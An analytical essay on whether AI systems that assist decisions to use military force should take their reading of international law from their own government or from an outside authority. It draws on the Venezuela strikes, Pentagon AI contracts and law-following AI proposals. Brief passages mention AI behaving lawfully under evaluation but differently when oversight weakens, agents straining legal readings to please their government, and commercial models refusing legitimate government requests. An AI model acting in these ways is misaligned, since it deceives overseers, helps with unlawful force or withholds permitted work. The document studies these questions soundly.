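# Tying an AI system's judgments on the use of force to authorities outside its own government

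## When international law allows a state to use force

International law forbids states to use force against one another except in a few cases. Lawyers call the rules that define those cases the law on the resort to force, or *jus ad bellum*. Until recently, only ministers, generals, diplomats and their legal advisers had to apply them. Governments are now bringing AI systems into the work that precedes a decision to fight, and a law-following AI, which obeys its principal except where obedience would break the law, needs an interpretation of these rules. That interpretation can come from the government that runs the AI, or from a body or text which that government does not control. The choice matters mainly because the rules are unclear. They are short, the main ones date from 1945 or earlier, and states disagree about what several of the key terms mean.

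### The ban and its exceptions

The main text is the Charter of the United Nations. Article 2(4) forbids member states to threaten or use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the purposes of the organization. The Charter does not define force. *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024) sets out what a group of specialists take the existing law to be. The manual is not legally binding, but it is a useful guide to where states agree and disagree. On its account, force means at least coercive conduct with destructive physical consequences. A missile that misses can count, and so can an invasion that meets no resistance. Surveillance flights do not count, even when they violate another state's airspace, and neither does economic pressure, although developing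 countries have argued over the years that it should.

The Charter has two exceptions to its ban on the use of force. The first is action by the Security Council, a UN body of fifteen states, five of which are permanent members with a veto. Under Articles 39 and 42, the Council can find that a situation threatens the peace and decide on military action, usually by authorizing named states to use force. The second exception is self-defence. Under Article 51, a state keeps its "inherent right" to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace. The state must report to the Council immediately after acting, but it doesn't need anyone's permission beforehand.

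The ban on force does not cover force used with a state's consent. A government may, for example, invite foreign troops to fight insurgents on its own soil. Its consent must be clear and freely given, the foreign troops must stay within its limits, and the government can withdraw it at any time. An armed group cannot give consent, even for territory it controls. Consent does not have to be public, which makes it hard for outsiders to check, and governments have invented it in the past. The Soviet Union claimed that the local government had invited it into Hungary in 1956 and into Czechoslovakia in 1968. Iraq claimed an invitation from a "Free Provisional Government of Kuwait" in 1990.

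Graham also lists rescuing a state's own nationals abroad as a lawful ground for force. Only a few states support humanitarian intervention, which means using force without Security Council authorization to stop something like a genocide.

### Armed attack, necessity and proportionality

A government with neither an authorization nor an invitation will nearly always have to argue self-defence, so the definition of "armed attack" matters a great deal. Graham defines one as a deliberate use of force against a state, normally an invasion or hostile intrusion, or force that causes or is liable to cause casualties or significant damage to property. The target can be outside the state's own territory, such as its embassy, warship or base abroad. Several small attacks in a continuing pattern can add up to one armed attack. A missile that flies across a border because of a technical fault is not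 an armed attack, even if it kills people, though the government of the country it hits may not believe that it was an accident.

States disagree about how serious a use of force must be to count as an armed attack. Germany, France, Finland and the International Court of Justice hold that only grave uses of force qualify. The United States has long maintained that the right of self-defence potentially applies against any illegal use of force. If a patrol kills two of another state's soldiers in a border skirmish, the American view may entitle the soldiers' state to respond with force in self-defence. On the other view, that state has probably suffered an unlawful use of force that falls short of an armed attack, and it must find another remedy. An AI system that followed the American view would help with an operation that a system following the other view would refuse.

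Customary law places two limits on a state's use of force in response to an armed attack: necessity and proportionality. Neither appears in the text of Article 51, but nobody seriously contests them. Necessity means that a state may use force only when, and only for as long as, other means will not end the attack, so it may not retaliate for an attack that is over. Proportionality means that the force must not exceed what it takes to stop the attack and restore the state's security. A defender may use more force than the attacker did, and may use it on the attacker's territory, if ending the attack requires that.

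Both limits depend on what counts as "ending" an attack, and governments have interpreted this broadly. When the United States went to war in Afghanistan in October 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September, it told the Security Council that it was acting to "prevent and deter further attacks". Graham treats this as state practice that supports going somewhat beyond repelling an attack.

### The Caroline and the meaning of "imminent"

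Whether a state may strike before an attack has begun is one of the hardest questions in this body of law, and lawyers still approach it through the *Caroline* dispute. In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada were camped on Navy Island, in the Niagara River. British forces crossed to the American side and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that they accused of supplying the camp. Forcese's *Impasse* reports that Britain's later evidence of imminent danger was an affidavit from an American whom the raiders had taken prisoner. The prisoner said that on the night of 29 December the ship's watch had told the company to sleep well, because they would be ferrying more men the next day.

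In a letter of April 1841, the American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, set out what Britain would have to show. The need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and the raiders must have done "nothing unreasonable or excessive". Later lawyers derived three tests from this passage: necessity, proportionality and imminence, the last from "no moment for deliberation". They have never settled whether the raid itself met these tests. *The Merits of the Case*, a chapter on the dispute, quotes one historian who thought that it "hardly met" Webster's requirements and notes that many scholars, then and now, think it did. The incident is also an odd model for anticipatory self-defence, force used before an expected attack has begun, because, as Graham points out, insurgents operating from American soil had already attacked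 Upper Canada by the time the boat burned.

On its face, Article 51 allows self-defence only if an armed attack "occurs". Some lawyers read those words as narrowing an older, wider right, while others read them as only one example of when that right applies. Graham reports that people in both camps now accept some right to act early, and the manual distinguishes cases by how far the attacker has gone. Once the attacker has launched a missile, the target need not wait for it to land. Before the launch, state practice supports a right to strike if the attack is imminent. If the attacker only has the weapons and a presumed intention to use them some day, a strike is unlawful.

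States disagree about the middle case, in which an attacker has committed to an attack but not yet begun it. Germany holds that a strike on an attacker "who has not yet initiated an attack" is not lawful self-defence. Australia's Attorney-General argued in 2017 that a state may act once the attacker is clearly committed and the victim would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. The same strike could therefore be lawful under Australia's test and unlawful under Germany's. The Australian test is also hard to reconcile with Webster's "no moment for deliberation", since a government whose last good chance is approaching may have plenty of time to deliberate.

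### Who decides, and how the law forms

In most areas of domestic law, a judge would eventually settle such a disagreement, but there is usually no court with automatic jurisdiction over disputes between states. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, cannot take up a dispute on its own initiative and can hear a case only if the states involved have consented. They can consent through a special agreement for one dispute, a clause in a treaty, or a standing declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction in advance. *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, the UN register of these standing declarations, listed 74 of the 193 UN members in July 2024. States may attach reservations to their declarations that exclude whole categories of dispute.

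So each state judges its own case first. In 1928, while negotiating a treaty to renounce war, the United States' representative wrote that every nation alone "is competent to decide" whether it must go to war in self-defence. The Charter weakened that claim, because the Security Council can now step in at any time and other states can reject the justification. But a government still forms its legal view, uses force, and explains itself afterwards.

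What other states say in reply matters because much of this law is customary international law, which is unwritten and forms from what states do in the belief that the law requires or permits it. The *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018), from the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, require both a general practice and a belief among states that the practice is a legal right or obligation. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but need not be old. States must follow it because of that belief, which lawyers call *opinio juris*, rather than out of habit. Evidence of the belief includes public statements, diplomatic letters and governments' legal opinions. Silence can also count if states were able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A state that clearly and persistently objects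 while a rule is forming can be exempt from it. The Commission leaves open whether this applies to the small class of rules from which no state may depart, in which Graham includes the core ban on force.

When a government's lawyers write that a certain kind of strike is lawful, they are interpreting the law and also adding a little evidence of what it is, which makes the law harder to look up. One state's opinion cannot create a general rule, but the rule may shift if enough states say the same and the rest stay silent.

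### Where AI enters

A separate body of law, called *jus in bello* or international humanitarian law, governs how a state fights once fighting has begun, including which targets soldiers may attack and how they must treat prisoners. The two bodies of law apply independently, so whether a war is legal does not determine whether an army fights it legally. An army fighting a lawful war of self-defence can still commit war crimes, for example. Both bodies of law have a rule of proportionality, but the rules differ. In humanitarian law, the rule compares the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage of a particular attack. In the law on when a state may use force, it concerns how much force is needed to end an armed attack on the state.

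Nearly all the debate about military AI concerns international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, rather than the law on when a state may use force. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, call this neglect a regulatory blind spot. Their examples include a 2023 American-led political declaration on military AI, signed by 51 countries, which calls for legal reviews of AI capabilities but under humanitarian law. The "Blueprint for Action" from a summit in Seoul the following year, which 61 states supported, at least mentions the UN Charter.

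Erskine and Miller distinguish two ways AI can affect a decision to go to war. In automated self-defence, a system calculates and carries out the response itself. It might respond to a cyber attack, or the autonomous submarines of two rival navies might react to one another until the exchange amounted to a use of force that no person had ordered. In the second, a decision-support system gives predictions or recommendations to people who make the final decision. Erskine and Miller concede that their forecast is partly speculative, but they regard the direct use of existing AI in these decisions as inevitable. Products on sale give this view some support. The American company Scale AI, for example, built Defense Llama on Meta's Llama 3 and offered it to strategic planners and decision-makers for uses such as "planning military or intelligence operations".

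For an automated system, the legal question arises at the design stage. The system may have no time to consult anyone, so its designers must decide in advance what it will treat as an armed attack and when it will treat force as necessary. Mistakes in those decisions could themselves be unlawful. *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Erskine's submission to the UN Secretary-General, includes a brief by the law professor Ashley Deeks on AI errors in the resort to force. Deeks thinks that such an error will probably put the state in breach of international law unless the mistake was honest and objectively reasonable, or some other recognized excuse applies, but adds that the law on this is still at an early stage.

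Decision support allows more time, and a request can look like ordinary staff work. Suppose an officer asks a planning system to prepare an air strike on a missile battery that belongs to a neighbouring state's army. The system works out the aircraft, route and time. It can also check the plan against the law on how to fight. The battery is a military target, and few civilians live near it. But that law doesn't determine whether the state may strike at all. The Security Council has not authorized force and the neighbour has not consented, so the strike would be lawful only as self-defence.

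Intelligence reports indicate that crews have begun fuelling the missiles, and the neighbour's president has made threats on television. Almost every reading of Article 51 would allow the strike if a missile were already in the air, and almost none would if the battery were merely standing there. With the missiles half fuelled, the German position probably rules the strike out, while the Australian one allows it if the neighbour is clearly committed to attacking and this is the last chance to stop the attack. The system would also need to know whether a warning or a telephone call between the two capitals might still work, because if so, the strike fails the test of necessity. No court will answer these questions before the aircraft take off, but the officer has attached to the request an opinion from the defence ministry's own lawyers that the attack is imminent and the strike is lawful.

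## What happens when the AI follows its own government's reading of the law

The opinion attached to the officer's request is a national interpretation, meaning a reading of international law that the government's own lawyers have adopted. A planning system will normally follow that reading unless its designers arrange otherwise, because everyone else in the chain of command does. This is close to an explicit rule in the United States, where an executive order President Trump signed in February 2025 forbids executive-branch employees from advancing, in their official work, an interpretation of the law that contradicts the president's or the Attorney General's. The order does not mention AI systems, but a department that buys one will probably expect the same of it.

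### Who writes the opinion, and who can challenge it

Lawyers at the State Department, the Pentagon and elsewhere in the American government advise on the use of force. On the largest questions, the most authoritative opinion usually comes from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small Justice Department office that advises the president and executive agencies on the Attorney General's behalf. A political appointee runs the office, which decides which of its opinions to publish. Agencies treat those opinions as binding, whether published or not. OLC's approval also protects people from prosecution in practice, because the department that would bring charges has already called the conduct legal. In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder said he would not prosecute interrogators who had relied in good faith on the department's advice, although OLC had by then withdrawn much of it.

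OLC mainly asks whether American law gives the president the power to act, rather than whether international law allows the action. In 1989 it concluded that, under American law, the president may order arrests abroad that breach the ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. An operation can therefore pass OLC's review and still violate the Charter.

People outside the executive branch have few ways to challenge such an opinion. Congress can pass a law against an operation, but it needs two-thirds of both houses to overcome a veto. Courts usually decline to rule. When members of Congress sued over the bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, the federal appeals court in Washington held that they lacked standing, meaning the kind of personal injury that entitles someone to bring a case. The owners of a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory that American missiles destroyed in 1998 had a more obvious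 injury. But in 2010 the same court refused to judge whether the attack was justified, because it considered that a question for the elected branches.

### From the boat strikes to the raid on Caracas

On 2 September 2025, American forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean and killed eleven people. Trump said they were members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, and were carrying drugs to the United States. The State Department had designated the gang a terrorist organization that February. The designation allows sanctions and prosecutions but does not authorize military force.

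The legal justification developed over the next two months. In a report to Congress on 4 September, Trump invoked self-defence and said that some states in the region were unable or unwilling to deal with the threat from their territory. Under the contested "unwilling or unable" theory, a state may strike an armed group in another state that will not or cannot stop it. About a month later, the administration notified Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that the smugglers were "unlawful combatants". The change mattered because soldiers in an armed conflict may kill enemy fighters without trying to arrest them, while police in peacetime generally may not kill a suspect who poses no immediate threat to life.

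OLC had approved the strikes in a classified opinion. According to press accounts that autumn, the opinion also concluded that the people who carried out the strikes would not be open to prosecution. Members of Congress could read it in November, but the administration did not publish it at the time.

By then a deadline was approaching under the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 statute that requires a president to end "hostilities" within 60 days unless Congress approves them. The head of OLC, T. Elliot Gaiser, told lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities, largely because they put American forces in so little danger. So the administration justified killing the crews by calling the campaign an armed conflict, while denying that it amounted to hostilities that needed Congress's consent. An AI system that followed the government's interpretation would have accepted both positions and kept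 helping with the strikes, which had killed more than 100 people by the end of the year.

On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed targets in and around Caracas, captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug and weapons charges. The administration described this as a law-enforcement operation with military support. OLC had cleared it in an opinion dated 23 December, which the Justice Department released in redacted form in January. OLC concluded that the president did not need Congress's approval, because the expected fighting would fall short of "war" in the constitutional sense. It did not decide whether the raid would comply with international law, and relied on the 1989 opinion for the view that international law did not limit the president's domestic authority. A planning system that looked to OLC for a reading of Article 51 would have found that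 OLC had cleared the raid without interpreting the article.

Critics had strong replies to both justifications. Graham's manual defines an armed attack as a deliberate use of force against a state, and selling drugs, though harmful, is not that. Even the broad American view of self-defence requires an illegal use of force that has already happened or is imminent. Critics also denied that there was an armed conflict, because the cartels were not engaged in sustained, organized fighting against the United States. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said in October 2025 that the strikes violated human rights law and had to stop.

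The raid on Caracas is, if anything, harder to defend under the Charter. An indictment in New York does not entitle a state to bomb another state's capital. The Security Council had not authorized force, and Venezuela had neither attacked the United States nor consented. Washington did not recognize Maduro as the legitimate president, so its lawyers can argue that his refusal didn't count, but someone with authority would still have had to consent. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was deeply concerned that the rules of international law had not been respected.

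### What "any lawful use" means in a military AI contract

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes deals from July 2025, worth up to $200 million each, under which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026, six days after the raid, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services.

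According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth told Anthropic at a meeting on 24 February that it had three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March. The Pentagon justified the designation in a memorandum, partly on the ground that Anthropic's terms "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law".

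Neither of Anthropic's restrictions concerned the decision to go to war, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. But the memorandum included a complaint that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active operations. Press reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Maduro in Venezuela, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news blog's account of a later ruling. The district court could not tell whether the executive who raised the matter was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use, but the Pentagon still counted the question against the company.

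OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. The terms published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) permit use "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law, operational requirements", and established safety and oversight protocols. They bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The published terms do not specify who settles disagreements about what is lawful. In practice the Pentagon will decide first, on the advice of its own lawyers and under any relevant OLC opinion. OpenAI can terminate the contract if it thinks the government has broken the terms, but the operation may be over by then.

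OpenAI says later legal changes would not loosen the contract's limits, because the contract refers to the surveillance and autonomous-weapons laws and policies "as they exist today". This may help with those subjects, but the published wording does not mention the UN Charter or the War Powers Resolution. Fixing the text of a law also does not fix how the government interprets it. Gaiser's advice to Congress, for example, left the text of the War Powers Resolution unchanged.

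A model may still refuse a request that the contract allows. OpenAI says it keeps full control over its "safety stack", the software and training that limit what its models will do, and has not agreed to supply models with the guardrails off. But The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (September 2026) disclosed a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. The Intercept obtained the document through a freedom-of-information lawsuit that asked only for final contracts. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not final. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in none of its active contracts with OpenAI, but outsiders cannot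 check that claim because the corresponding passage in the later classified agreement is fully redacted.

Wanting fewer refusals can be legitimate. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In military work, a false refusal, in which the AI refuses to help with lawful force, could lead to deaths. But a refusal rate also counts justified refusals. A developer could lower it by making the model better at telling lawful requests from unlawful ones, or by making it comply with both.

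The courts have not decided what "lawful" means in these contracts. On 27 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one of two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, but accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation, two to one, under a broader statute. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority read that statute to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive, and noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly"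 during military operations. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the statute did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The majority's reasoning could also apply to a company that trained its model to refuse unlawful force, since that training would be another limit the Pentagon had not approved. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. The request was still pending then, and the September ruling leaves the designation in force unless a court overturns it.

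### The argument for an outside authority

An outside authority is a body or text, not controlled by the government that runs the AI, from which the AI takes its view of whether force is lawful. The argument for using one goes like this:

1. An AI system that takes its view of the law from its own government's lawyers will not refuse, on legal grounds, anything those lawyers have approved.
2. Those lawyers work under political pressure, and hardly anyone reviews their opinions on the use of force.
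3. So if the system is supposed to stop its government from using force unlawfully, it must get its view of the law from somewhere else.

The opening premise is true almost by definition, but a system that follows the national interpretation can still stop an officer who acts without legal clearance or goes beyond it. On 2 September 2025, American forces struck the boat again and killed two survivors of the first attack. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. A system that followed the manual would have had good grounds to refuse a second strike aimed at the survivors, even if it accepted OLC's view of the campaign as a whole.

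*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a government's AI needs legal limits because it could otherwise become an "AI henchman", a system loyal to its principals and willing to break the law for them. A human subordinate may refuse an illegal order for fear of prison, but nobody can meaningfully punish an AI system, and legal immunities protect many of the officials who would give it orders. An AI that follows its own government's reading of the law restrains subordinates who exceed their authority, but it does much less to restrain a president who can obtain a favourable legal opinion.

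People disagree about how easily presidents can obtain a favourable legal opinion, because government lawyers sometimes refuse. In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify part of a secret surveillance programme that President George W. Bush had approved after the attacks of 11 September. Bush renewed it anyway, but changed it after senior officials prepared to resign. Later that year Jack Goldsmith, the head of the department's Office of Legal Counsel, withdrew a 2002 opinion that had defined torture very narrowly. The lawyers did restrain the government in both cases, but neither concerned a decision to use force, and the torture opinion had stood for almost two years. Lawyers may also have prevented operations that never became public, so the known cases probably understate their influence.

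The record on the use of force is less encouraging. In 1956 the British Prime Minister, Anthony Eden, excluded the Foreign Office's legal adviser from planning for the Suez invasion because the adviser thought that attacking Egypt would be illegal. In 2011, when the bombing of Libya reached the 60-day limit, both OLC and the Pentagon's general counsel thought that the limit applied, but President Obama sided with other government lawyers, who argued that the campaign did not amount to "hostilities". In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the army and air force, and said that he did not want lawyers who would be roadblocks to the president's orders. That November, NBC News reported that the senior lawyer at the military command responsible for the boat strikes had warned that they could be extrajudicial killings, and that more senior officials had overruled the warning. Government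 lawyers can clearly influence a leader who wants to stay within the law, but the evidence that they can stop one who is determined to act is much weaker.

Outside bodies are partial too. States vote in the Security Council according to their interests and alliances, and the United States can veto any resolution that condemns its own operations. This is a serious problem, because a biased body may be wrong about the law and may cause false refusals that endanger the country. But the government that wants to use force cannot normally rewrite that body's position the week before an attack. The argument requires an authority that is independent of the deploying government, but not necessarily a neutral one.

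A bigger gap in the argument is that "somewhere else" could mean another domestic institution. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would have AI systems follow the law as American courts interpret it, and their firmest proposals concern domestic powers such as surveillance and policing. Courts have issued plenty of judgments on those powers but very few on the use of force abroad, because they so often refuse to rule on it. Congress could write the standard into a statute, although O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave open whether requiring government AI to follow the law would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch.

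The developer could also train a model to interpret the Charter and other legal texts itself. The model would then not depend on the government's lawyers, but a private company would have a large influence over how it interprets the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations when it had asked for only two restrictions. Many people who dislike Hegseth's methods would share that concern if a company's training decisions determined which wars its government could fight. Relying on an international court or a published legal text could also face democratic objections, but the legal standard would not come from the government or its supplier.

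## What it means to tie an AI's judgment to an outside authority

Two proposals from 2025 describe AI agents that obey their principals only within legal limits. One would hold agents to the law in general, and the other to a particular treaty. Neither covers decisions to use force in much detail, but they raise most of the design choices involved in tying an AI to an outside authority.

### Law-following AI

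*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, should serve their principals loyally but refuse to break the law for them. Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can already read and reason about statutes and judgments. They would instead give an agent "a strong motivation to obey the law" in general and let it look up what the law currently requires.

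They say an agent that works for the government must follow the constitution and must not commit murder, but they don't demand obedience to every law, and they treat jaywalking as much less important. They also want governments to test such agents before using them and reject any that fall below a minimum standard of law-following.

The proposal leaves open how an agent should decide what the law means. An agent relying on its own judgment might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and act on them. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing to have the agent predict how a court would rule, which ties its view of the law to a human institution. American federal judges do something similar when a case depends on a question of state law that the state's courts have not settled. The agent's prediction has to exclude some things that affect real cases, so it may not reason that an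 act is lawful because it could bribe the judge, hide the evidence or obtain a presidential pardon.

Asking how a court would judge an action works badly for rules that courts never get to apply, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. The law on the resort to force is close to the worst case, because American courts and the International Court of Justice rarely rule on it. Designers who ask how a court would judge an air strike must choose the court and suppose that it had jurisdiction.

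In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) raises the more basic objection that nobody yet knows how to make an advanced agent follow the law reliably. An agent may show "performative compliance", behaving lawfully under evaluation but differently once oversight weakens. That is a good reason not to depend on a law-following system as the only safeguard, but it applies equally whichever authority the system follows, so it doesn't help in choosing one.

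### Treaty-following AI

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) applies the same idea to agreements between states. A treaty-following agent carries out its government's instructions except where they would breach a designated treaty. The main aim is to make promises between governments more credible. If two rivals agree not to use AI agents against each other's power grids, each may suspect that the other's officials will order an attack anyway. An agent that refuses such orders makes the promise more credible, if each side can verify what the other has deployed. O'Keefe made a similar suggestion in an earlier blog post, *Law-Following AI 3*, using two rival AI companies as the main example.

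Maas and Olasunkanmi describe one way the agent could work. Before it accepts a goal or takes a step, it looks for treaty provisions that the plan might breach and works out the plausible readings of each. If the text is unclear, it consults other rules of international law or the rulings of a body the treaty designates. It then estimates how likely the plan is to breach the treaty and compares the result with a level of "acceptable legal risk", which the treaty could set. If the risk is too high, the agent refuses and may suggest another plan. A full legal analysis of every request would take too many resources, so the agent might analyse only those that look doubtful.

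Some part of the system has to assess the whole operation. If one agent plots a route, another allocates fuel and a third schedules the aircraft, each may conclude that its own task is lawful even though the strike is not. Maas and Olasunkanmi raise this problem for teams of agents in general, and it seems especially likely in military planning, where staff already divide the work into small tasks.

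By default, a treaty-following agent would interpret its treaty under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement with rules for interpreting treaties. The agent would read the words in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. It would also consider later agreements between the parties, their practice in applying the treaty, and other relevant rules of international law. It could consult the negotiating records if the meaning was still ambiguous or the result would be absurd. The United States never ratified the convention, but the State Department has said that it reflects customary law. Under these rules, the views of the deploying government's lawyers are at most evidence of one party's practice. The parties could also write special rules of interpretation or create a tribunal for their agents to follow.

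Maas and Olasunkanmi confine the proposal to new treaties written with AI agents in mind, and leave existing law to later work. They reason that if the idea fails with a text drafted for the purpose, it will probably fail with older ones too. A new treaty could be extremely long and detailed, with separate provisions for individual military bases or submarine cables, because agents can read far more text than diplomats. Article 51 of the UN Charter, by contrast, is a few lines long. Nobody is going to redraft it for AI agents, and the limits of necessity and proportionality come from customary law.

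A model's own reading of the law also deserves the least trust on questions of custom. Maas and Olasunkanmi report experiments in which Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked language models about customary international law. The models could describe the correct method for identifying a customary rule, and their answers looked plausible. But when pressed, they turned out to have searched the general literature, including reports by non-profit organizations, instead of using that method and looking for evidence of what states do and what they believe the law to be. Newer models may do better, but a user could not tell from a plausible answer alone whether a model had used the correct method. For the law on force, it therefore seems safer to give the system an authority's conclusions about custom than to have it work them out alone.

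### Four ways to use an authority

Designers who have chosen an authority still have to decide how the system will use it. The system can treat the authority's decisions as permission or as prohibition, take rules from it, or try to predict what it would decide. This choice can matter as much as the choice of authority. It arises in the opening section's example, where the Security Council has not authorized a strike on a neighbour's half-fuelled missiles.

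If the system treats the Council's approval as permission, it helps only with force that the Council has authorized, so it refuses to plan the strike. It would also refuse if the missiles were already in the air, although Article 51 lets a state defend itself without asking anyone first. Applied as a general rule, this requirement is stricter than the Charter. It makes more sense for an operation whose only possible legal basis is an authorization.

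If an AI system treats an outside authority's condemnations as prohibitions, it refuses to help only with what the authority has already condemned. It would help with a strike that has not happened yet, because the Council has said nothing about it. If the system instead needed the Council's permission, the same silence would lead it to refuse. Prohibition therefore works better against long campaigns than against surprise attacks. If a system had treated the statements of the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, as prohibitions during the American boat strikes of 2025, it would have helped with the first strike in September and refused to help with those that followed his condemnation in October.

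An authority can instead supply rules, which the system applies to the facts itself. Graham's manual would allow the strike if an attack is imminent, and forbid it if the neighbour has missiles and might use them some day. The system must decide which description fits a half-fuelled missile battery. Rules cover far more cases than permission or prohibition, but the facts usually come from the deploying government, which can influence the judgment by telling the system that the crews have begun fuelling, even if it cannot change the definition of "imminent".

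The last option is for the system to predict how the authority would rule if asked. The International Court of Justice is the obvious authority to predict, since its job is to give legal rulings. It has never decided whether a state may strike before an attack begins, so the system would have to estimate a probability from the Court's judgments on related questions. Few of these predictions would ever be tested, because few of the cases would reach the Court.

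Predicting the Security Council would be a worse way to judge whether an operation is legal. For many operations, the most likely outcome is that a permanent member would veto any resolution, but a veto is weak evidence of whether the operation is legal. The exclusion that O'Keefe and colleagues propose for bribes and pardons would also have to cover vetoes and alliances, which would leave little of the Council's behaviour to predict.

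### The best reading and a defensible one

Both rules and predictions leave room for interpretation. Maas and Olasunkanmi distinguish the "best" reading of a text, which a neutral judge would reach, from a "defensible" reading, which a competent lawyer could argue for without embarrassment. A text may have several defensible readings, and a government's lawyers often pick the one that suits their client. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that a state would deploy agents that ignored the state's interests when choosing among such readings.

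States have fairly good reasons not to bind their agents to a neutral view of the law. A government that did so would give up options that a rival kept if the rival's agents took whichever view was convenient. States also help to make the law on the use of force by asserting their views of it. If Australia had always deferred to the most widely shared reading of self-defence, it could not have argued in 2017 for a state's right to act when it has its last chance to prevent an attack. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise think that some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to develop.

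Maas and Olasunkanmi think states might tolerate small differences in how their agents apply a treaty. When the treaty governs the use of force, those differences may not stay small. Suppose two rival states each have an agent that accepts a broad but defensible reading of "imminent". One state moves missiles forward as a precaution, and the other's agent classifies this as preparation for an attack and helps to plan a strike. The first state's agent detects the planning and concludes that its own state also has a right to strike. The two states are now closer to war, even though both agents used readings that some governments accept.

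Letting an agent rely on any defensible reading also brings back much of the problem that the outside authority was meant to solve. Government lawyers are experts at producing such readings, so the agent will seldom refuse. Language models have a related tendency to give users the answers they want. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that an agent might favour its government by straining an interpretation or assuming facts that are possible but very unlikely. O'Keefe's *Law-Following AI 3* suggested the opposite default for agreements between AI developers, with any ambiguity resolved in favour of more constraint.

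The wording of a rule can mislead an agent even without pressure from its government. Hernandez Delgado argues that an agent trained on the letter of the law will look for actions that satisfy the words but defeat their purpose. An agent trained on the spirit of the law needs moral judgment to find that purpose, which brings back the disputes about values that the law was supposed to avoid. Iraq's claim that its own puppet government in Kuwait had invited it in shows the danger of literalism, because the invitation had the right form. But the objection overstates the difficulty. The Vienna Convention requires interpreters to consider a treaty's purpose, and nobody needs a complete theory of ethics to see that a government installed by an invader cannot consent to the invasion. Harder cases do need judgment, and it is better for an outside authority to exercise it than for the agent to do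 so.

An agent whose job is to restrain its own government should aim for the best reading. It will often be unsure what that reading is, so it also needs a rule for acting under uncertainty.

### When the system should refuse

An agent that refused whenever there was any chance of illegality would be useless in a field as unsettled as this one. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents should probably run some legal risk, but they don't say how much. The right amount depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

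Let p be the probability that an act is unlawful according to the chosen authority. Let L be the cost of false compliance, in which the system helps with unlawful force, and D the cost of false refusal. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the system helps, it makes a mistake with probability p, so the expected cost is p × L. If it refuses, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × D. Refusing is the better choice when

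p × L > (1 − p) × D,

which rearranges to

p > D / (D + L).

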